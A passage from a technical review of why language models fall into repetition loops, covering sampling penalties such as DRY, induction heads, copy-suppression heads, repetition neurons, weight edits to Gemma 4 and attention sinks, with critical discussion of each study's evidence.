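A newer penalty, DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), is designed to avoid this damage by penalising repeated sequences instead of repeated tokens. It checks whether the most recent tokens match an earlier passage and penalises only a token that would extend the match. With default settings, the penalty for extending a match of $M$ tokens is $0.8 \times 1.75^{M-2}$ when $M$ is at least 2. This gives a penalty of 1.4 for a match of 3 tokens and about 70 for a match of 10.

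*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann et al.) tested, on three models, a penalty on tokens that would extend a repeated sequence. The penalty lowered the share of steps that extended a repeated sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. Random changes to the logits, made equally often, lowered it only to 12.1%. This is evidence that breaking a loop takes a change aimed at the repetition itself, and that small random changes have little effect.

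To protect formatting, DRY stops matching at newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, and never penalises those tokens. Chen and Wang noticed that these exceptions turn DRY back into a fixed penalty for many loops. If the longest stretch between such symbols has 6 tokens, a match can't exceed 5 tokens and the penalty can't exceed 4.3, so every position with $q$ above about 0.9985 stays locked. If the longest stretch has 8 tokens, the penalty can reach 13.1, which is enough to break most loops.

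They tested this by inserting colons into ordinary sentences at regular intervals. Of the spans that locked under top-p, 94% stayed locked under DRY with a colon after every 4 tokens, 61% with one after every 6, and 0.2% with one after every 8. When they inserted semicolons, which DRY does not treat specially, none of the 2,843 spans stayed locked. In ordinary generation by six models, all 199 loops that occurred despite DRY had at most 7 tokens between the symbols it treats specially.

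Their fix, DRY-C, adds a penalty based on how often a passage has recurred. It finds earlier places where the latest 24 tokens also appeared, ignoring the special symbols, and counts how often each candidate token came next. A token that came next twice gets a penalty of 0.8, which triples with each further occurrence. Chen and Wang also tried this count penalty without DRY's penalty for long matches. The table gives the combined results for 1,800 structured outputs from five models.

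| Settings | Outputs with a loop | Loops that ran to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default sampling | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY-C | 34 | 0 |
| Count penalty alone | 92 | 1 |

DRY-C doesn't prevent a loop from starting. In Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the loops that still appeared typically ended after five or six repetitions.

DRY's penalty for long matches can cause mistakes, because calculations often reuse the same expressions. On a set of 500 difficult maths problems, it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 83.0% to 68.8%. In one case the model correctly worked out $(a+5)(b+2)$ but gave $(a+5)(a+2)$ as its answer. The count penalty alone kept accuracy within about one percentage point of default sampling. Weidmann and colleagues had found no loss with DRY, but on easier problems and with a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, so both results may be right.

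Neither DRY nor DRY-C distinguishes an unwanted loop from repetition the user asked for. When Chen and Wang asked two models to copy a given text several times, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10% with either method.

### How loops begin

All of these calculations start with a repeated span already in the text, so they explain why a loop continues but not why it starts. Pipis and colleagues attribute the start of loops in reasoning models to learning errors.

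Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, show that the probability of a loop lasting *n* steps is at most *pqⁿ*, where *p* is the probability of entering the loop and *q* is the probability of staying in it at each step. Halving *p* halves this bound. For a loop of 100 steps, lowering *q* from 0.99 to 0.97 divides the bound by almost 8.

They also tested how easily a small change can prevent a loop. They generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model, found where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens there with other likely ones, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p sampling. The greedy result is stronger evidence, because without the replacements the model would have written exactly the same loops again, whereas under top-p sampling, drawing a new continuation at random would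 have avoided many of them anyway. About 40% of the loops under greedy decoding persisted despite the change, which suggests that something in the earlier text was also contributing to the repetition in those cases.

The rising probabilities also don't show what causes them, and Xu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined the network itself. Researchers usually attribute the copying to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

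## Attention heads that copy earlier text

An induction head and a head in an earlier layer form a circuit that completes any pattern of the form A B ... A with another B. Transformers with more than one layer develop this circuit early in training, so they can copy a phrase they have just written. This doesn't prove that the circuit causes repetition loops, and experiments that removed induction heads have produced opposite results.

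### How the circuit works

Suppose the text so far is "the dog barked and the dog", and each word is one token. An attention head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the current position $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ for every position $j$ up to it. The share of its attention that goes to position $j$ is

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position gets.

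The earlier head in the circuit attends to the previous token and copies its identity into the current position. The vector at "barked" then contains the information that the previous word was "dog". In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "dog" matches keys that encode "dog" as the previous word. The head therefore attends to "barked" and raises its logit.

If the only candidates are "ran", "barked" and "slept", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, adding 2 to the logit of "barked" raises its probability from 0.245 to 0.71. Once the model has written "barked", the same circuit raises the logit of "and", then "the", then "dog", and then "barked" again.

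*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by this copying behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, which the model could not have learned in training. The paper also reported signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds the previous "dog" and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

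Researchers often search for these heads by their attention alone. For example, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of $N = 1{,}000$ common tokens written twice and gives each head the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

The first term is the attention from position 1,001, where the first token appears again, to position 2, which holds the token that originally followed it. A head that always put all its attention on the token that followed the earlier occurrence would score 1. The score does not measure whether the head raises or lowers the logit of the token it attends to.

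### The original evidence

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They measured how much a model gains from earlier text by comparing how well it predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this gain rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in log-probability. At 0.4, the model gave the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period.

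Copying also made some predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the abrupt change, the model was better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter", because it predicted "Dursley" again.

One-layer models can't form the circuit, because it needs one head to read what an earlier head has written. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the key before it, which makes the earlier head unnecessary. One-layer models then showed the same jump in their use of earlier text. In small models without feed-forward layers, ablating heads showed that nearly all of the gain came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and showed only that the heads and the gain appeared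 together.

Later work extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced performance on artificial token sequences to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In a model with 3 billion parameters, performance dropped sharply but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

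These experiments tested prediction rather than loops. Induction heads also do not copy at every opportunity. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that induction heads in Llama2-7B attended strongly to an earlier item when the context called for repeating it, but not in a control text. A full explanation of loops therefore has to include why nothing stops the copying.

### Why more copies could strengthen the copying

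Olsson and colleagues compare induction heads to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which predicts by finding similar past cases and improves as it gets more of them. Each repetition of a phrase adds another case with the same continuation.

A simple calculation shows how this could produce self-reinforcement. Suppose a 10-token phrase follows 200 tokens of other text, and the head gives the matching position in each copy 100 times as much weight as any other position. After $n$ copies, the share of its attention on matching positions is

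$$\frac{100n}{100n + 9n + 200}$$

This is 32% after one copy, 48% after two, 67% after five and 84% after twenty, and it cannot exceed 92%. Each copy increases the amount the head adds to the repeated token's logit, but by less than the copy before. The probabilities of repeated sentences follow a similar curve, rising quickly and then levelling off.

Real heads don't necessarily give each match a fixed weight, but some do spread their attention over several copies. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) gave GPT-2 Small three copies of a 65-word passage. While processing the third copy, two heads in layer 6 attended to the matching places in both earlier copies.

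### Loops that a prompt requests

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that induction heads cause loops, in the preprint *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They asked five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a word between 2 and 512 times. For requests above 8, they supplied the first 8 tokens of the answer. As the requested number grew, all the models eventually overshot it by a wide margin, often continuing until the output limit.

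To find the induction heads, they used activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. The clean text was a string of random tokens in which a token A was followed by B, and which ended with A again. The corrupted text had a random token in place of B. They copied the output of one head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run and calculated

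$$I = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where each $\ell$ is the logit of B. If B has a logit of 12 in the clean run and 2 in the corrupted run, a head that raises it from 2 to 4 has an importance of 0.2. They labelled the top 2% of heads as induction heads.

They then added up the absolute importance of the induction heads, divided it by the total for all heads, and called the result the toxicity ratio. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio rose sharply over 512 tokens of requested repetition and stayed fairly low while the model answered test questions. They described the heads as toxic whenever the ratio reached 0.65, a threshold they chose themselves.

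A rise in this ratio is unsurprising, because they selected the heads for their influence on a copying task and then gave the model another copying task. The model fails by continuing past the 512 repetitions requested, but the ratio could be just as high at the 300th, when the model is doing what the user asked. Wang and colleagues argue that miscounting is not the cause, because the models nearly always wrote too many words rather than too few. But a model that had lost count could easily overshoot, because another copy is the obvious next word at nearly every step.

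The models also looped more readily on common words and often stopped early on rare ones. An induction head can copy any token, so this difference suggests that something else also affects whether a loop continues.

The preprint includes informal proofs that high toxicity sustains itself and makes the model's predictions increasingly certain. For a single repeated word, one result requires the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, to fall by at least 65% of its maximum at every toxic step. That can't happen twice in a row, because entropy can't fall below zero.

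The best evidence in the preprint is an intervention in which Wang and colleagues divided the output of each induction head in Qwen2.5-7B by $\log(t+2)$, where $t$ is the generation step. The table shows how many times the model wrote the word when prompted to write it 512 times.

| Change to the induction heads | Repetitions written |
|---|---|
| Output divided by $\log(t+2)$ | 118.9 |
| Output divided by $t$ | 186.7 |
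| Output halved | Ran to the limit |

Weakening the heads stopped the runaway repetition, and perplexity rose only from 2.21 to 2.25. But the model stopped after less than a quarter of the requested repetitions, although Wang and colleagues claim in the preprint's text that it followed requests accurately up to 512. At step 100, dividing a head's output by the step number $t$ leaves 1% of it, while dividing by the logarithm of $t$ leaves 22%. If the heads' strength alone sustained the loop, dividing by $t$ should have produced fewer repetitions than dividing by the logarithm, but it produced more. Wang and colleagues also did not weaken randomly chosen heads for comparison.

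Even a cleaner result would not show whether the same heads sustain natural loops, which nobody requested. Mahaut and Franzon's comparison suggests that natural and prompted loops may rely on different heads.

### Opposite results from removing the heads

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) collected 100 texts in which Llama-3.1-8B had begun to repeat itself under greedy decoding without being asked to. They then generated the texts again and removed the induction heads at the point where the repetition began.

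Removing the top 3% of induction heads, or 31 of the model's 1,024 heads, sharply reduced the number of repetitive texts. Removing random heads also reduced it somewhat, perhaps because almost any disturbance can make greedy decoding produce different text. Lee and colleagues, for example, prevented many loops just by replacing two tokens. When Doan and colleagues removed more than 3% of the induction heads, repetition increased again.

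Removing induction heads also made the model worse at learning from examples. Given ten labelled examples, the intact model could learn to recognise simple patterns such as "XHXH". Without the top 3% of induction heads, the share of patterns it recognised fell by 53 to 77 percentage points across five tasks, and some of its outputs were broken.

In contrast, an informal, independent experiment posted on an online forum found that removing induction heads increased repetition. Removing the six strongest induction heads from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) raised the rate at which tokens recurred within 20-token windows by 0.31 on average, while removing other heads lowered it by 0.02. The increase was largest with about four heads removed and smaller with more removed. GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) showed a weaker effect in the same direction.

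The project also restored the original activations in the altered model, which reversed 96.5% of the change. This confirms that the removal caused the extra repetition but doesn't explain how. The experiment covered only two small models from 2019, and its measure would count a second "the" within 20 tokens as repetition even if no phrase recurred.

The two results could both be right. Doan and colleagues removed the heads after a loop had begun, when doing so would mainly weaken the copying. In the forum experiment, the model wrote without those heads when it wasn't looping, so it lost a way of using its context. Riley and Chiang's example of a model that ignores context and writes "the" forever shows why such a loss could increase repetition. The rebound in Llama-3.1-8B after larger ablations fits this explanation, but the decline in GPT-2 Small after the fourth head was removed does not.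 The project's author suggested that further damage made the output too random to repeat.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to remove the same heads from one model both before and after a loop begins, and count loops separately from locally repeated tokens. They would also need to distinguish heads that promote copying from heads that suppress it, since GPT-2 Small has both.

### Heads that work against copying

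In GPT-2 Small, attention head L10H7 mainly lowers the logits of words that the model is about to copy. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. L10H7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

They checked this account against the head's weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the 10 whose logits the head lowered most when attending to it. In 95.7% of cases in a simplified test of its attention, the head attended most strongly to the token the model was predicting. When they removed everything the head did except these two functions, it kept about 77% of its effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text.

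L10H7 also works against induction. On repeated random tokens, it lowered the logit of the correct continuation more than any other head in GPT-2 Small. Olsson and colleagues had already reported heads that attend to the same place as induction heads but suppress the token there. Someone searching by attention alone could therefore mistake a suppressing head for a copying head. If the forum experiment removed any suppressing heads, that would help explain why repetition rose, but nobody has tested this.

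Suppression also makes ablations harder to interpret. In one task, GPT-2 Small had to predict the name "John" after a text in which John and Mary went to a shop and Mary gave milk to someone. Three heads copied the name, and the suppressing heads partly counteracted them. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three copying heads, the suppressing heads had less to suppress, so they lowered the logit of "John" less. This change accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Other heads took over some of the copying. Removing a copying head can therefore have a small effect even if the head normally contributes a lot.

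Copy suppression may help prevent loops, but these experiments did not test it while a model was looping. In the name task, it was too weak to change the model's top choice. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in the Pythia models, another open family, but did not work out how those heads operate.

### How people and GPT-2 predict repeated text

People, like language models, expect repeated text to continue, but they remember it less exactly. Vaidya and colleagues showed 100 online participants five spoken passages of about 50 to 110 words, one word at a time, with each passage repeated one to three times. Roughly every 13 words, participants had to guess the next word. They knew that passages would repeat but not where.

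For one passage, the correlation between people's and GPT-2 Small's accuracy across words was 0.87 on the first reading, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. GPT-2 was almost perfect after seeing a passage once, while people improved slowly.

Starting in layer 6, heads commonly attended to the word that had followed the previous occurrence. To weaken this long-distance copying, Vaidya and colleagues added a recency bias to the heads in one layer at a time. Before the softmax, they changed the score of a word $k$ positions back by $\alpha/k^{c}$, with separate values of $\alpha$ and $c$ for each head. They fitted these values to human guesses on one passage and tested them on the other four.

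In layer 6, the bias raised the correlation with people on later readings by 0.2 and lowered it on the first reading by only about 0.03, but it raised perplexity on ordinary stories by more than 40%. The balance was better in layer 9, where the bias produced the largest improvement on repeated text and raised perplexity by about 15%.

The bias brought the model closer to people whichever layer it was applied to, including layers before the induction heads. Either other parts of the model also retain information about the passage, or changing the heads' input has the same effect as changing the heads themselves.

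The experiment measured GPT-2's predictions on repeated text that people had prepared, where predicting a repeat was correct. It doesn't show that a recency bias would prevent loops. The bias weakens copying from 64 words back, but in a short loop the previous copy is only a few tokens away, where the bias could strengthen copying.

### Attention during a loop

The preprint *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined attention while models were looping. In selected heads from layers 16 and 20 to 22, attention settled on a few positions in the recent repeated text and stayed there from one step to the next. The preprint shows this only in example plots, and doesn't count how many heads behaved this way or compare them with induction scores.

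Language models normally cache the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. (A value is the information a head reads from a position.) The preprint argues that reusing this cache stabilises the loop. But a complete cache can't do this by itself, since recomputing the same keys and values would give the same output apart from rounding. The argument is more plausible for systems that save memory by keeping only the tokens that have received the most attention, because they may keep the loop's tokens and discard the rest of the text.

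LoopGuard monitors the last 256 tokens for signs of a loop, such as few distinct tokens or a long run of very confident predictions. If the signs persist, it deletes the repeated section from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of older text and some recent text from outside the loop.

Xu, Wu and colleagues tested it on two sets of prompts designed to cause loops. One asked for structured lists of the people, places and organisations in long news transcripts. The other asked the model to interpret a story, correct its interpretation, expand it and start again. They generated all outputs using greedy decoding, with a limit of 2,500 tokens.

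| Prompts and model | Loop rate, full cache | Loop rate, LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Lists, Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 1.3% |
| Lists, Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 1.7% |
| Repeated revision, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 2.7% |
| Repeated revision, Llama-3.2-1B | 94.7% | 2.3% |

The timing of the pruning mattered, since a version that pruned the cache throughout generation still looped in 79.8% of outputs, even though it intervened more than twice as often as the full LoopGuard method. On a separate question-answering test, LoopGuard scored 53.6, slightly higher than the 50.5 with the full cache.

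These rates overstate how completely LoopGuard prevents looping. An output counted as a loop only if it reached at least 2,480 tokens, so one that repeated for a while and stopped before then would not count. LoopGuard usually intervened three to five times per output, which suggests that the model kept returning to repetition. The preprint also doesn't report whether the lists were correct after the deletions. The revision prompts included an explicit instruction to keep going.

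Still, the intervention is strong evidence that a loop continues because the model can attend to its own repeated text. It can't show which heads are responsible, because deleting part of the cache hides that text from every head. The deletion also changes the input to the feed-forward layers, where other researchers have found neurons that promote repetition.

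## Neurons and internal features that promote repetition

A feed-forward layer has no direct access to earlier tokens, but it can respond to information that attention heads have brought to the current position. If the heads bring in information about a repeated phrase, some neurons may respond by further raising the logit of the phrase's next token. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons and only 1,024 attention heads, so Doan and colleagues expected that switching off selected neurons would control repetition more finely than removing heads.

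### Finding neurons that respond to repetition

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a loop begins. They studied three English models (Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B) and a Japanese one, LLM-jp-3-1.8B. From each model they collected 1,000 texts in which the same ten tokens occurred three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They counted the repetition as starting where the phrase appeared for the second time, and gave each neuron $n$ the score

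$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n - a_n$$

where $a_n$ is its average activation over the 30 tokens before that point and $\bar{a}_n$ is its average over the 30 tokens after it. They called the neurons with the highest scores repetition neurons.

Only a few neurons had very high scores. In Gemma-2B, the activations of the top four kept rising as the repetition went on, much as the probabilities of repeated sentences do. In every model, the last layer had the most repetition neurons, and the middle layers had a second cluster. Hiraoka and Inui suggested that the neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and those in the last layer produce the copy. In Gemma-2B, both clusters were in layers that also had many induction heads, but the other two English models showed no clear match.

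A high score shows only that a neuron is active during repetition, so Hiraoka and Inui also tested whether these neurons affect it. They took 100 new looping texts per model and set the repetition neurons to zero from the point where each text began to repeat. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than switching off random neurons. In one text, Gemma-2B listed things to love about a home and then wrote "The driveway?" over and over. With 600 repetition neurons set to zero, the model wrote "The driveway?" once and continued with an ordinary paragraph.

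In the reverse experiment, adding 1 to the repetition neurons' activations in texts that had not looped caused more loops than doing the same to random neurons. In one text about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then began copying sentences from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons promote copying of earlier text. But activating random neurons also caused many loops, and activating 500 repetition neurons raised Gemma-2B's perplexity on Wikipedia text above 100, so some of the loops may have occurred because the intervention badly damaged the model.

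Hiraoka and Inui estimated that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. The experiment doesn't support assigning a percentage, because the effects of removing components are not additive. Suppose two groups of neurons each add 2 to the loop token's logit, which is 3 higher than the next-highest logit. Removing either group alone leaves a lead of 1, so greedy decoding continues the loop and neither group seems to matter, but removing both ends the loop. If the lead were only 1 to begin with, removing either group would end the loop, and each would seem fully responsible for it.

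### Middle layers and late layers

Doan and colleagues found that switching off repetition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B impaired pattern recognition most when the neurons were in the late layers. They switched off 250 at a time in the early, middle or late layers and gave the model the pattern-recognition tasks they had used for induction heads. With ten labelled examples, switching off late neurons lowered the share of patterns the model recognised by 38 to 68 percentage points, compared with 2 to 7 points for middle neurons and less than 2 for early ones.

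Removing the late neurons cut repetitive output by up to 40%. Removing the middle neurons also reduced it, and harmed other performance much less. In translation into English, removing the middle neurons changed BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations, by less than one point, while removing the late neurons lowered it by between 3.6 and 12 points.

When Doan and colleagues removed the late neurons together with the top induction heads, recognition fell by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. They concluded that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons. The neurons probably also receive information about the pattern by other routes, perhaps from weaker induction heads that were still in place. If they depended entirely on the top heads, removing those heads would already have stopped them from activating, and removing the neurons as well would have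 reduced recognition little further.

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes neurons an awkward unit to study. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a separate network that learns to approximate an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx \sum_k f_k d_k$$

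where each $d_k$ is a learned direction and only a few of the strengths $f_k$ differ from zero. Each direction is called a feature, and a feature may draw on many neurons.

According to *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Yao and colleagues used logits to choose which layers to examine, then looked for features that became active on repetitive text they had constructed. The features were concentrated in the middle and final layers, like the repetition neurons, and suppressing them reduced repetition. Because the text was constructed, the features might respond to repetition in general and not only to uncontrolled repetition.

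### Editing the weights of Gemma 4

Lazaridis and colleagues made permanent changes to the weights of four Gemma 4 models. They used eight prompts that asked for lists, such as the constellations, the 151 original Pokémon, or the episodes of the TV series *Firefly* and *The Wire*. They ran each prompt eight times with the models' optional reasoning ("thinking") on and eight times with it off. In the worst cases, 7 of the 8 runs looped.

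To choose an edit, they recorded one looping output from each model. They zeroed each layer's attention or feed-forward output in turn and measured the change in the probability of the next loop token. Within a promising layer, they estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the loop token's log-probability changed with that activation. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the log-probability, it contributes about 0.2. They then tried edits on complete outputs and kept those that prevented loops with little effect on general tests.

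The 26B model needed a different kind of edit because it is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers has 128 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and selects a few for each token. The held-out runs in the table had prompts and random seeds that were not used to choose the edits.

| Model | Edit | Loops in the original runs (of 128) | Loops in held-out runs (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
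| E4B | 3 neurons removed | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons removed | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| 26B | 3 experts removed | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

Across the four models, loops on held-out prompts fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. Four of the six held-out prompts were rewordings of the original prompts. The other two asked for US states and chemical elements, and no model looped on them even without an edit. After Lazaridis and colleagues accounted for the small number of prompts, the overall reduction was still statistically clear, but the reduction in any single model was not.

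In the preprint, reversing the sign of one neuron in layer 10 of E2B eliminated all 13 loops in the original runs. In the held-out runs, it removed five loops and introduced three, so the total fell only from 6 to 4. The number of outputs that ended naturally also fell, from 90 to 81 of 96. The two-neuron edit prevented more loops but left some lists less complete.

Lazaridis and colleagues compared each chosen edit with five random ones of the same size and type in the same layers. The chosen edit beat all five in E4B, in E2B without thinking, and in 31B with thinking. It was not clearly better than the random edits in 26B or in E2B with thinking, and 31B without thinking had no held-out loops to remove.

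The random edits also reduced looping. In 31B with thinking, 13 of 48 runs looped without an edit, 3 with the chosen edit, and an average of 8.4 with the random edits. In 26B with thinking, the corresponding counts were 5, 2 and 2.4. Some of the reduction from random edits may be chance, since each unedited count comes from a single set of 48 runs. Still, comparing the chosen edit only with the unedited model would have overstated how much the choice of components mattered.

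### Why the rankings did not reveal one circuit

If a fixed set of neurons caused the loops, analyzing different loops should identify roughly the same neurons. Lazaridis and colleagues repeated their analysis on six loops from E4B and six from 31B. The layer with the strongest effect never matched the layer they had edited. Even between loops from the same prompt, the correlation between neuron rankings averaged only 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

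The search for the 31B edit shows the same problem. The model tended to get stuck repeating the title "The Message" when prompted about *Firefly* and "The Detail" when prompted about *The Wire*. Removing only the neurons that ranked highly for both prompts left 9 to 11 loops in 64 runs. Removing the top 1,000 neurons for *Firefly* and the top 100 for *The Wire* left no loops. This is why the edit involves so many neurons, and it seems to combine fixes for two different loops.

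In E2B, the best layer to edit differed from the one that produced the loop. At one point in a constellation loop, the model gave "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", a probability of 0.99997. Zeroing the feed-forward output of layer 13 reduced this to 0.017, zeroing that of layer 15 reduced it to 0.002, and zeroing the attention output of layer 14 reduced it almost to zero. However, removing neurons from layer 15 made looping worse, because the model settled on another constellation.

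The successful edit was in layers 10 and 12, where the same test had shown almost no effect. Zeroing the important layer-10 neuron at that position changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001. Lazaridis and colleagues found the layer only by trying edits in layers 8 to 20 and generating full responses. They suggest that the neuron's small effect accumulates over hundreds of tokens, but they did not measure this.

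In Qwen3.5-4B, a model from another family, reversing 100 neurons reduced the number of looping outputs from 181 to 104 of 400, according to one detector. The edit stopped looping in 111 outputs and introduced it in 34 others. Almost half of those 111 outputs still ran to the length limit.

### What the edits and the penalty did to the output

Lazaridis and colleagues also tested the edits on longer outputs, giving the two larger models up to 8,000 tokens on the three prompts most likely to cause trouble. In the 31B model, the edit reduced detected loops from 26 to 12 of 48 outputs, but endless self-correction rose from 6 to 26. The model would propose an episode title, reject it and start again until it ran out of tokens. Blocking the loop doesn't supply the title if the model can't recall it. The number of outputs that ended naturally fell from 16 to 10.

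In the unedited 26B model, a mild repetition penalty of 1.15 raised the number of natural endings from 14 to 29 of 48, while the edit alone reduced that number to 9. But stronger penalties can be harmful. At a penalty of 1.30, at least 20 of E4B's 30 programs in the Rust programming test contained invented names or invalid code. The penalty also changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus".

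At a penalty of 1.15, all 30 programs passed the same review, and 31B wrote valid code even at 1.30. The edited E4B also passed in all 30 attempts without a penalty. These results come from a single programming prompt, so they don't establish a safe penalty for code in general.

### When a model cannot keep repeating

Some models have the opposite problem and eventually drift into unrelated text when asked to repeat one word many times. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this failure to how models treat the first token of a text.

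A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even if no position is useful. Many heads put much of their attention on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. Yona and colleagues found that models create the sink in two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token, and then certain neurons, often a single one, add very large values to its vector. Later layers attend strongly to that vector.

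Repeated words can trigger the same process. The first attention layer outputs a weighted average of value vectors. At the first token there is nothing earlier to read, so the average is simply that token's own value. Now suppose a prompt of 20 tokens precedes a long run of one word, whose value is $v$. If a head spreads its attention evenly, its output after $n$ copies is

$$\frac{20}{20+n}\,\bar{v}_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{n}{20+n}\,v$$

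The prompt's share is 50% after 20 copies and about 4% after 500. The output approaches $v$, which is what the layer would produce if the word stood alone at the start of a text. Position information doesn't prevent this, because in these models it affects the attention weights but not the values.

Yona and colleagues proved that as the number of repetitions of a word grows without limit, a transformer's final vector approaches the one it would produce for that word alone. In the limit, the model would predict the next token as if it had seen the word once and no prompt, which would explain why it starts producing unrelated text.

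Yona and colleagues' measurements in Llama-2 supported the explanation. After 500 copies of a word, the output of the first attention layer was close to its output for that word alone. The vectors of repeated words grew longer with each repetition, until they were about as long as the vector of the first token. Zeroing the neurons that create the sink greatly shortened the vectors in a test with 1,200 repeats of tokens from "Another one bites the dust". They found similar behaviour in Llama-1, Llama-3 and Mistral.

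Zeroing those neurons is a risky remedy because it also shrank the vector of the real first token, and models need the sink to write fluently. Yona and colleagues developed a more targeted patch and report that it corrects the failure without reducing performance on other tasks.

When Wang, Yin and colleagues asked models to repeat a word, the models usually wrote too many copies instead of drifting away from the word. The two groups tested different models, and drift may also appear only after more copies than the 512 that Wang, Yin and colleagues requested.

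### Early layers in uncontrolled loops

Most searches for repetition neurons and features pointed to the middle and final layers. Zhang and colleagues argue in a preprint that signs of a loop appear in much earlier layers. They worked mainly with models that accept both images and text, and used specially constructed inputs that made the models repeat one or two tokens without stopping.

For each layer $l$, they compared what its attention or feed-forward part added to the residual stream at matching points in successive repetitions:

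$$v_l = \text{average of } \left|r_{l,\,t+q} - r_{l,\,t}\right|$$

Here $r_{l,t}$ is the layer's contribution at token $t$ and $q$ is the length of the repeating unit. Each layer's score combines the average change, divided by the change in ordinary text, with a measure of how much it varied between nearby layers. The layer with the lowest score was always among layers 0 to 3 for loops, and between layers 9 and 18 for ordinary text.

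This result may be partly an artifact of the measure. Each time a token recurs, the earliest layers receive nearly the same input, so their contributions should hardly change in any short loop. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing repetition that the prompt requested. They gave one model five images and asked it to describe each in a sentence and then write a given word exactly ten times. The scores were similar to those for ordinary text.

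In the two examples printed in the preprint, the ten repeated words make up only about a third of the output. The published formula starts the comparison at the repetition only if the repeated unit covers more than half of the output. Otherwise the comparison includes everything from the first token, so these scores would mostly reflect the description. Asking for several hundred copies would be a fairer test.

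The interventions are better evidence that early layers matter. Zhang and colleagues weakened 5% of the coordinates (individual numbers) in the residual stream's vectors at the chosen layer. This reduced loop rates by an average of 57% in the image-and-text models, while average accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 80.5% to 80.0%. But the effect varied widely. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the loop rate fell from 100% to 0% for altered images, but only from 32% to 28% for one kind of text prompt.

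Another test used pairs of prompts that were identical except for a suffix that caused looping. Replacing the chosen first-layer coordinates in the looping run with their values from the normal run stopped 80% of the loops, compared with 40% when the same number of random coordinates were replaced. Adding the difference between the two runs to the normal run produced a broken two-token answer but no loop. The coordinates therefore helped to sustain these loops, but changing them was not enough to create one.

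### What a successful edit shows about cause

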